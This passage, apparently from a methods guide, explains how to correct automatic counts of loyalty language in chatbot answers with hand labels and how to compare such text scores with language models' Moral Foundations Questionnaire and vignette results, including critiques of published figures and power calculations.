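| Prediction-powered inference | ± 1.8 | ± 2.7 | ± 3.3 |
| PPI++ | ± 1.6 | ± 2.6 | ± 3.0 |

Only the last two methods show that Model B raises loyalty more often. More generally, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the older correction in large samples. But it can't fully correct for a very poor tool. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 5.

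Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, works with unequal sampling, such as a sample with extra flagged answers. A statistical model first predicts the hand label of every answer from the tool's label and any other useful information. Answers that nobody labelled keep their prediction, and the others get a corrected score:

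corrected score = prediction + (hand label − prediction) / chance of selection

Suppose ten answers are all about loyalty, each has a prediction of 0.2, and each had a one-in-ten chance of being picked for hand labeling. If people label one of them, its score becomes 0.2 + 0.8 / 0.1 = 8.2. The other nine stay at 0.2, so the ten scores add up to 10 and their average is 1, which is correct. A single score means little, but averages over many answers are right even if the predictions are poor. The researcher can also use the scores in a regression, for example to test whether loyalty comes up more often in dilemmas about friends.

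Egami and colleagues tested the method with 100 hand labels on collections of about 500 texts. In a misinformation task, a language model labelled 78% of the texts correctly, but the rate calculated from its labels was off by 9 percentage points. The 95% intervals from the model's labels contained the true rate less than 1% of the time, compared with 96% for the corrected estimates. The correction was modestly better than using the hand labels alone, reducing the typical error from 5.0 points to 4.3. In a task where the language model was right only 61% of the time, the error fell from 5.0 to 4.9.

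Both methods depend on a few assumptions.

- The researcher controls the sampling. Design-based supervised learning needs to know each text's chance of selection, which must be above zero. The basic form of prediction-powered inference needs a plain random sample.
- The hand-labelled answers come from the collection under study. Labels for last year's version of a chatbot can't correct the scores of a new one.
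- The tool didn't learn from the hand labels that correct it, so the researcher needs a separate sample for developing a prompt. If there are too few labels for that, Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a method that uses the same labels to train a classifier and correct it.
- The hand labels are right. If both coders overlook loyalty between coworkers, the corrected rates will overlook it too.

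*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared design-based supervised learning with PPI++ on regressions with four datasets. Design-based supervised learning was more accurate on average, but on one dataset it did worse than the hand labels alone, and the researchers could not find out why. PPI++ is probably the safer choice for a simple loyalty rate with a plain random sample.

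### How many hand labels a rare category needs

Measuring recall requires coders to read many answers, because only those containing loyalty language count towards it. If the true recall is 0.5, coders need about 100 such answers to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. To find that many in a random sample, they would have to read about 1,000 answers if loyalty appears in 10% of them, and about 2,700 if it appears in 3.7%, the rate in the Reddit corpus.

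Adding flagged answers to the hand-coded sample improves the estimate of recall much less than the estimate of precision, because all the missed answers are unflagged. In the example, only 1.1% of Model A's unflagged answers are about loyalty, so coders would have to read nearly 900 of them to find ten. If the tool gives scores, it is better to sample more heavily from unflagged answers that scored just below the threshold, then weight the answers to correct for the uneven sampling. The sample must still include some answers with very low scores, because the tool may have missed loyalty there too.

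Estimating the overall loyalty rate takes fewer labels than estimating recall. In the example, about 500 random answers per model were enough to detect a four-point difference, but detecting a two-point difference would take roughly four times as many. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues found that both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 hand labels. Even 200 is probably too few for a rare category, because at a rate of 3.7%, 200 answers would include only seven or eight loyalty answers.

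Researchers can use the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to plan how many hand labels they need. The paper also warns against counting automatic labels as hand labels. Adding 10,000 automatic labels to 500 hand labels does not give the precision of 10,500 hand labels. Based on the margins in the table, PPI++ makes Model B's estimate with 500 hand labels about as precise as one with 700 hand labels alone.

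### What to report

Another researcher should be able to repeat the study and recalculate its results from the following details.

- The tool's exact version, with its word list, threshold or full prompt, and the dates on which it ran.
- The number of answers, dilemmas and refusals for each model.
- How the researcher chose the hand-labelled answers, and each one's chance of selection.
- The coders' instructions, what they could see, the four agreement counts, and kappa.
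- Who settled disagreements, and whether that person also reviewed answers on which the coders agreed.
- For each model, a table of the tool's labels against the final hand labels, with and without weights.
- Recall and the false-positive rate for each model, with intervals. Fiedler also recommends reporting how much the tool's quality differs between models.
- The flagged rate and the corrected rate side by side, with the correction method and what the intervals take into account.
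- Any ranking that changes after correction, and any difference whose interval includes zero.
- The answers themselves with both coders' original labels, if the model provider's terms allow publication.

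## Comparing text scores with questionnaire answers

Accurate counts of loyalty language can still disagree with questionnaire scores. People's writing only weakly predicts their loyalty scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), and language models' MFQ scores poorly predict the advice they give. Neither result alone shows which measure is wrong.

### People's posts and their loyalty scores

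For *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (2021), Kennedy, Atari and colleagues collected 107,798 Facebook posts by 2,691 volunteers who had also completed the MFQ. The average participant had written 40 posts, or 1,158 words in all.

The researchers turned each person's posts into numbers in nine ways, from dictionary counts to the encoder BERT, then used regression to predict the person's MFQ scores. They fitted each regression on four fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest. The table gives the share of the variation in MFQ scores that each of six of these methods explained. Guessing the average score for everyone would explain 0%.

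| What the regression used | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) counts | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| MFD 2.0 counts | 2.8% | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| MFD 2.0 with word vectors | 6.1% | 8.0% | 10.1% |
| Counts of general word categories (LIWC) | 8.3% | 13.7% | 16.8% |
| Topics | 8.8% | 15.6% | 17.2% |
| BERT | 11.7% | 18.8% | 20.9% |

For loyalty, the 2.8% of variance explained by MFD 2.0 corresponds to a correlation of about .17, and the 11.7% explained by BERT to about .34. Knowing how often someone uses MFD 2.0 words reduces the typical error in guessing their loyalty score by only about 1.4%, and BERT reduces it by about 6%. The dictionary figures overstate how well loyalty words alone predict loyalty scores, because each regression used all of the dictionary's categories. Some of the 2.8% could come from people who score high on loyalty using more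 sanctity words.

General language predicted loyalty scores much better than moral vocabulary did. The regressions didn't include age, sex or politics, so BERT may have picked up signs of who someone is, such as posts about church or military service, rather than loyalty language the dictionaries had missed. Those signs may correlate with high loyalty scores. A chatbot study that gives every model the same prompts removes most of this information, since the researcher chooses the topics.

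The evidence for loyalty words alone is even weaker. *MFTCXplain* (Trager and colleagues) summarizes this research as showing that people who scored higher on care, fairness or sanctity used more words from the matching category, but people who scored higher on loyalty or authority did not. *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language*, an earlier conference abstract by Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2020), also reports no link for loyalty, though it reports links for care, sanctity and authority (a negative one, with vice words).

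With 2,691 people, even a correlation of .04 would be statistically significant, so a small sample probably does not explain the missing link for loyalty. Overlap between foundations could explain it. When the researchers analysed single word categories, they entered all five MFQ scores together, so loyalty scores had to predict loyalty words beyond what authority and sanctity scores already predicted. This is a harder test than a simple correlation.

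It could also be due to a shortage of loyalty language. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* used trained classifiers to label 111,886 Facebook posts and found moral language in only 2.2% of them. Fairness made up 47.5% of the moral content and care 31.4%, leaving 21.1% for the other three foundations, including loyalty. Even if loyalty made up all of that 21.1%, which is a large overestimate, a person with 40 posts would have written only 0.19 loyalty posts on average, and most people would have written none. A count based on so little text is mostly noise. Prompts about moral dilemmas avoid this problem because they give a chatbot many more occasions to mention loyalty.

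Which foundations are detectable in people's language may also vary by country or platform. Fairness was the hardest MFQ score to predict from the Facebook posts, but *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use*, a study of Japanese Twitter users, found that fairness predicted the use of moral language.

### Models' questionnaire scores and their advice

The main test on language models comes from *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, in which Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models the MFQ and compared the results with the models' advice. They ran each model five times. The loyalty score for advice, which they call "ingroup", was the share of 43 everyday dilemmas in which GPT-4o judged that the model's advice fitted the loyal side. The comparison covered 16 models because Centaur didn't follow the instructions for the advice task well enough.

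The models gave loyal advice in 32% to 46% of the dilemmas. Their scores were higher for fairness (59% to 71%) and lower for authority (23% to 34%). These percentages depend partly on how often a model takes a side. GPT-4o could mark advice as ambiguous, and ambiguous advice never counts as loyal, so a model that gives evenly balanced advice gets a low score on every foundation.

Jung and colleagues did not find that models with higher loyalty scores on the MFQ gave more loyal advice. They describe the correlations for all the foundations as negative or weakly positive, but give no separate number for loyalty in the text. They conclude that the MFQ has low ecological validity, meaning that it doesn't reflect behavior in realistic tasks.

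This result concerns which choice the advice favors, not the words it uses, and the loyal choice isn't always obvious. In one example, an employee wonders whether to report a colleague whose poor performance is hurting the team. The scoring counts not reporting as disloyal, presumably because the employee owes loyalty to the team. Someone who puts the colleague first would give the same advice the opposite score.

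GPT-4o's judgments matched human labels in 88% of 100 answers, which is good enough for rough averages. A bigger problem is that most of the models' loyalty scores were very close together. Fourteen of the 16 fell between 32% and 40%, and only Qwen 3 4B (45%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (46%) stood apart. The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of reliability, the share of the differences between models that isn't random variation between runs:

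reliability = 1 − (variance due to random variation between runs / total variance of the models' averages)

With loyalty scores written as proportions, the variance of the 16 models' average scores is about 0.00155. A model's score typically has a standard deviation of 0.045 across runs, so random variation adds about 0.0004 to the variance of the five-run averages. The reliability is therefore 1 − 0.0004 / 0.00155, or about 0.74. Without the two highest-scoring models, it drops to about 0.2, so the order of the other 14 is mostly noise and no questionnaire could predict it well.

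The questionnaires did agree to some extent. Models with higher MFQ authority scores also scored higher on a questionnaire about benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection (correlation .43). Psychologists find the same link in people. Agreement between two questionnaires is weaker evidence than agreement between a questionnaire and advice, because a model's habits in choosing ratings can affect both questionnaires in the same way.

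### Vignette ratings and the reasons behind them

Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, collected ratings and text about the same acts. They gave 90 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes to six models: GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V-3. Most were from 2024 and early 2025, well behind today's systems. For each vignette, each model rated how wrong the act was from 0 to 4 and wrote one sentence to justify the rating. The models did this five times, with the vignettes in a different order each time, producing 2,700 ratings, each with a justification.

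The researchers used the models' public chat pages and reported a randomness setting of zero, although such pages don't usually offer that setting. They also told the models that answers should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning, which may have made the answers more consistent.

The models rated loyalty violations least wrong, at 1.50 on average, and fairness violations most wrong, at 2.86. Claude's average for loyalty was 1.19, GPT-4's 1.30 and Gemini's 1.42. According to the paper's discussion, violations of liberty, a sixth foundation in the vignettes, got the lowest ratings, but this contradicts the paper's results.

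Human raters in Clifford and colleagues' study also ranked loyalty last, at 2.0, so its low rank is not evidence that models give it less weight than people do. The half-point gap between 1.50 and 2.0 could reflect such a difference, but the two studies used somewhat different sets of vignettes.

The ratings of individual loyalty vignettes were not very stable. Oliver and colleagues measured stability with an intraclass correlation, which is near 1 if a model consistently rates the same acts as worse than others and near 0 if its ratings in one round don't predict its ratings in the next.

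| Model | Stability for loyalty | Stability for sanctity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Grok 3 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V-3 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Mistral | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The figure can be low even when the model's average loyalty rating is stable. If a model gives nearly every loyalty vignette a 1 or a 2, there are few real differences between vignettes, so small random changes are enough to bring the figure close to zero. To find out how stable the average is, a researcher would have to compare it across rounds.

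### Testing the 88.1% figure

The justifications could show whether a model that condemns a disloyal act does so because the act is disloyal. Oliver and colleagues labeled them using three methods. A keyword list identified the intended foundation in 56.0% of cases, and the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD) in 56.7%. A hybrid that combined both with a trained classifier reached 88.1%, and they base their conclusions about the justifications on this method.

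The hybrid's accuracy is misleading because the method uses the correct answers. The researchers called a case "easy" and kept its keyword label if the label matched the foundation that the vignette was written to violate. They then trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model based on word frequencies, on the 1,903 easy cases and used it to label the other 797.

All 1,903 easy cases are correct by definition. An accuracy of 88.1% on 2,700 justifications means about 2,379 correct labels, so the classifier must have labeled about 2,379 − 1,903 = 476 of the 797 hard cases correctly, or about 60%. This is respectable for a choice among six foundations in cases where the keyword list had failed. But a researcher with ordinary chatbot answers has no intended foundation to compare them with, and so can't separate the easy cases from the hard ones. The 88.1% therefore doesn't show how well the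 method would work on new text.

The number of easy cases is also inconsistent with the keyword list's accuracy. If the list was right 56.0% of the time, there should be 1,512 easy cases, not 1,903. With 1,512, the classifier would have got about 73% of the hard cases right. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The paper also gives two very different figures for loyalty recall, the share of justifications for loyalty vignettes that the method labelled as loyalty. The first is 91.6%, and the second is 45.8%, an average over six models whose individual figures range from 32.5% for Claude to 57.5% for Grok 3. When each text has one correct label, overall accuracy is a weighted average of the category recalls, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. In the first set of figures, however, overall accuracy is 88.1% and the lowest recall is 88.8%. The paper suggests that small errors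 in each category add up to a larger overall error, but this doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The second set is more believable because it fits the paper's accuracies for the individual models, which range from 61.8% to 76.4%. If it is correct, fewer than half of the models' justifications for loyalty vignettes were labelled as loyalty.

Two reasons are plausible. The models' justifications may have condemned the acts on other grounds, for example by calling a mayor who praises a neighboring town disrespectful, or they may have referred to loyalty in words the method didn't recognise. Labelling a few hundred of the justifications by hand would settle the question. Until then, the 45.8% shouldn't be read as the share of cases in which loyalty played a part in the models' judgments.

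### A disputed result on questionnaires and vignettes

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) gave the MFQ and the vignettes to Claude 2.1 and GPT-4, and two papers that cite it disagree about what it found. Oliver and colleagues cite it as evidence that models' scores on the two instruments do not correlate, while Jung and colleagues cite it for "reasonable validity but low reliability". Agreement between the MFQ and the vignettes would be the main evidence of validity in such a study, so these descriptions are hard to reconcile, and neither is a safe basis for a claim about loyalty.

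The study has only two models, so a correlation across models is always 1 or −1 (unless the models tie). Any meaningful correlation has to be calculated across something else, such as foundations or repeated runs.

A strong correlation across foundations between a model's questionnaire and text scores can reflect a ranking that it shares with other models. Suppose a model's MFQ means are 4.5 for care, 4.4 for fairness, 2.8 for loyalty, 2.7 for authority and 2.5 for sanctity, and its text mentions care most, fairness next and the other three rarely. The two sets of scores will correlate strongly, but so would those of almost any model that puts care and fairness first. The researcher could swap the text of two such models and get nearly the same result. To learn whether the measures agree about a particular model, the researcher should first subtract from each score the average of all models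 for that foundation on that measure. The adjusted scores can then be used to check whether a model with an unusually high loyalty score on the MFQ also writes about loyalty unusually often.

### Why the measures might disagree

The simplest explanation is that the measures capture different things. As *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* notes, the MFQ asks about relevance and the vignettes ask about severity. Advice shows what a model recommends when loyalty conflicts with something else, and a word count shows how often loyalty comes up. Without contradicting itself, a model could rate loyalty as very relevant, see little wrong with praising a rival town, advise people to report dishonest friends, and mention friendship in every answer. The measures also involve loyalty to different groups, since everyday advice is mostly about friends, relatives and colleagues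 and rarely about the user's country.

The questionnaire answers may also be unreliable. Jung and colleagues repeated the MFQ with small changes and measured the share of answers that stayed the same. The figures below are for the whole questionnaire, not loyalty alone.

| Change to the MFQ | Lowest share unchanged | Highest share unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | 41% | 85% |
| Answer options in reverse order | 40% | 72% |
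| "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:" | 61% | 97% |

People also change their answers when an item is reworded, and on this test the models were about as consistent as the 144 people in a comparison group. The changes after reversing the answer options are more worrying, because the order should make almost no difference to the meaning. A move of one point counts as a change here, so an average over six items could be steadier than these figures suggest. But if a model tends to pick whichever option comes first, reversing the scale will shift all six items in the same direction, and averaging won't remove that shift.

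Errors in the text scores could also hide a real relationship between models' questionnaire answers and their text. If a tool's recall differs between models, its scores could correlate poorly with answers to even a valid questionnaire.

Jung and colleagues also suggest that direct questions about sensitive opinions may trigger a model's safety training in a way that ordinary requests don't. A model might then give cautious ratings to an item about pride in one's country but still write a patriotic speech when a user asks for one. This seems more likely for sexism and racism, which they also tested, than for most loyalty items.

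Each explanation predicts a different result when the researcher changes one part of the study.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The measures concern different things | Rewrite the questionnaire items to cover the same ties and conflicts as the dilemmas | Agreement rises |
| The questionnaire answers are unreliable | Average over several wordings and both orders of the options | Agreement rises |
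| The text scores are wrong | Replace the tool's labels with hand labels | Agreement rises |
| Ratings trigger safety training | Ask for the same judgment as a rating and as a free answer | The two differ mainly on sensitive items |

The researcher should make these changes one at a time, because adding new items and hand labels together won't show which one improved the agreement. More than one explanation may be true, so a small rise in agreement after one change doesn't rule out the others.

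### Correcting a correlation for noise

Random error in either measure makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for this effect, called attenuation, in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the text score)

Dividing both sides by the square root gives an estimate of the true correlation:

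true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the text score)

In the Facebook study, the MFQ loyalty scale had a reliability of .72. Correcting for noise in the questionnaire alone raises BERT's correlation from .34 to .34 / √.72, or .40. The dictionary counts may need a much larger correction because most people wrote so little about loyalty. If the MFD 2.0 counts had a reliability of .3, which is only a guess, correcting for noise in both measures would raise their correlation from .17 to .17 / √(.72 × .3), or .37. The conclusion therefore depends strongly on the reliability assumed for the counts.

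A researcher can estimate the reliability of a text score by splitting the dilemmas into two random halves, scoring each half separately, and correlating the two sets of scores across models. This gives the reliability of half the material. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the reliability of the full set:

full reliability = 2 × half correlation / (1 + half correlation)

A correlation of .5 between the halves gives a full-length reliability of 1.0 / 1.5, or .67. Splitting by dilemma is better than splitting by run, because an estimate from halves that contain the same dilemmas does not account for the possibility that different dilemmas would have produced a different ranking. The figure of .74 for the advice scores has this weakness because it reflects only variation between runs.

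The reliabilities must also describe differences between models. The stability figures in the vignette study describe how consistently a single model distinguishes between vignettes, so they shouldn't be used in this formula. If a model rated every loyalty vignette 1 in every round, its average would be perfectly stable, but the intraclass correlation would be undefined.

Under this formula, a real relationship in the advice study could look weak. If the models' MFQ loyalty scores had a reliability of .5 and the advice scores had a reliability of .74, a true correlation of .5 would appear as .5 × √(.5 × .74), or about .30.

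The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which is false if, for example, the same system prompt shifts both the ratings and the text in one direction. It corrects only for random noise, so it can't fix a word list that counts "individuals" as betrayal. The interval around the correlation grows by the same factor as the correlation itself, so the correction can't make a nonsignificant result significant. Researchers should report both the observed and the corrected correlations.

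### How many models a comparison needs

A study of people can easily have thousands of respondents, but a study of models may have six. The smallest correlation that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level is:

smallest significant correlation = t / √(t² + n − 2)

Here n is the number of models and t is the critical value of the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For six models, t is 2.776, and the formula gives 2.776 / √(7.71 + 4), or .81.

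| Number of models or people | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 6 | .81 |
| 16 | .50 |
| 17 | .48 |
| 30 | .36 |
| 85 | .21 |
| 2,691 | .04 |

With the six models in the vignette study, a correlation of .75 between loyalty ratings and loyalty language would not be significant. The threshold for significance is slightly higher for rank correlations, which Jung and colleagues used, and is .89 for six models.

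Two correlations that fitted the theory also fall short of .48, at .43 between authority and benevolent sexism and .47 between sexism and racism, so 17 models were too few to confirm even these links. A weak correlation in the advice study does not rule out a moderate relationship either, because with 16 models an observed correlation of .30 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.23 to .69.

These calculations assume that the models are independent, but they aren't. The 16 models in the advice comparison come from five families (Gemma, Gemini, Llama, Mistral and Qwen), and models in one family share much of their training. A sixth Qwen model would therefore add less information than a first model from another company. A safer check is to recompute the correlation with one family left out at a time.

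A researcher needs about 29 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting an observed correlation of .5, and about 85 for one of .3. Noise in the scores makes the observed correlation weaker than the true one. More runs and dilemmas per model can raise the observed correlation by making the scores more reliable, but they don't increase the number of models.

Some researchers create a larger sample by giving one model many personas, such as a retired soldier or a young artist. The correlation between questionnaire and text scores then describes how consistently the model plays those personas. A model can reproduce the stereotype of a loyal soldier in both its MFQ ratings and its text, even if the two measures disagree when it answers without a persona. Jung and colleagues treated each model as one individual partly because results from such samples may depend on the chosen personas.

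### Is it loyalty or authority?

A loyalty text score that agrees with MFQ loyalty may still be measuring something else, most likely authority, since scores on the two foundations are often correlated. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports that among 1,282 Norwegians, loyalty, authority and sanctity scores correlated with one another at .64 to .67, but with care and fairness at only .08 to .37.

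A tool that responds only to authority language can still correlate with MFQ loyalty. If the tool correlates at .50 with MFQ authority, and MFQ authority correlates at .65 with MFQ loyalty, the tool will correlate at about .50 × .65, or .33, with MFQ loyalty. This is a real risk with trained classifiers, since Mformer tended to misclassify some loyalty vignettes as authority.

A discriminant check compares how strongly a score correlates with the concern it is meant to measure and with a neighboring concern. The following correlations are invented, and both tools are meant to measure loyalty.

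| Loyalty text score | With MFQ loyalty | With MFQ authority | With MFQ loyalty, authority held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | .45 | .30 | .35 |
| Tool B | .40 | .45 | .16 |

Judged by the first column alone, the tools look almost equally good. The second column shows that Tool B agrees better with authority than with the concern it is supposed to measure. The last column is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely the text score follows MFQ loyalty among models with the same MFQ authority score:

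partial correlation = (TL − TA × LA) / √((1 − TA²) × (1 − LA²))

TL is the text score's correlation with MFQ loyalty, TA is its correlation with MFQ authority, and LA is the correlation between the two MFQ scores, here .65. For Tool B, the partial correlation with loyalty is (.40 − .45 × .65) / √((1 − .45²) × (1 − .65²)), or .16. If the MFQ authority score is noisy, this calculation removes only part of authority's influence, so .16 may be too high.

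In the Facebook study, every method in the table above predicted authority better than loyalty, so a text method that predicts people's MFQ loyalty scores may be partly detecting a broader tendency to favor all three binding foundations. The comparison is not a proper discriminant check, because each regression could use every kind of word and the authority scale was slightly more reliable (.78 against .72).

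With only a few models, a researcher can't reliably tell a correlation of .45 from one of .30. Paired prompts are a better check. One pair changes only how close the user is to the other person, from a coworker they barely know to a friend of the same rank. Another pair changes only rank, from a coworker to a manager the user knows equally well. A good loyalty score should rise clearly in the first pair and hardly at all in the second. If a tool's loyalty rate rises from 20% to 55% for the friend and from 20% to 50% for the manager, the tool is probably responding to authority as well. Hand labels can show whether the models actually brought up loyalty to the manager.

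### The comparison these studies leave out

None of these model studies correlates loyalty word scores with MFQ loyalty scores across the same models. Jung and colleagues have the questionnaire scores, but they scored what the advice recommended rather than its loyalty words. Oliver and colleagues have moral text, but they used vignette ratings instead of the MFQ. A direct test needs both kinds of data, and the following design would distinguish between the main explanations for disagreement.

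- Models: at least 30, from as many developers as possible, with no more than two or three from one family.
- Questionnaire: all 30 MFQ items, each in two wordings and with the options in both orders, so that the study also has authority scores. An extra set of loyalty items should cover friends, relatives and colleagues.
- Text: answers to 40 dilemmas, from separate conversations that never mention the questionnaire.
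- Scores: loyalty words per 100 words, the share of answers that mention loyalty, and the share that endorse it, kept as three separate results.
- Hand labels: a random sample from every model, large enough to correct the automatic rates.
- Main result: the correlation of each text score with MFQ loyalty, with an interval, before and after the correction for noise.
- Checks: the same correlations with MFQ authority, and the main result without each model family in turn.

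The researcher should decide in advance which of the three text scores is the main one. Three text scores, two sets of loyalty items, and results before and after hand correction give 12 possible correlations. If there were no real relationship and the 12 tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. The tests overlap, which lowers that chance, but it would still be well above 5%.
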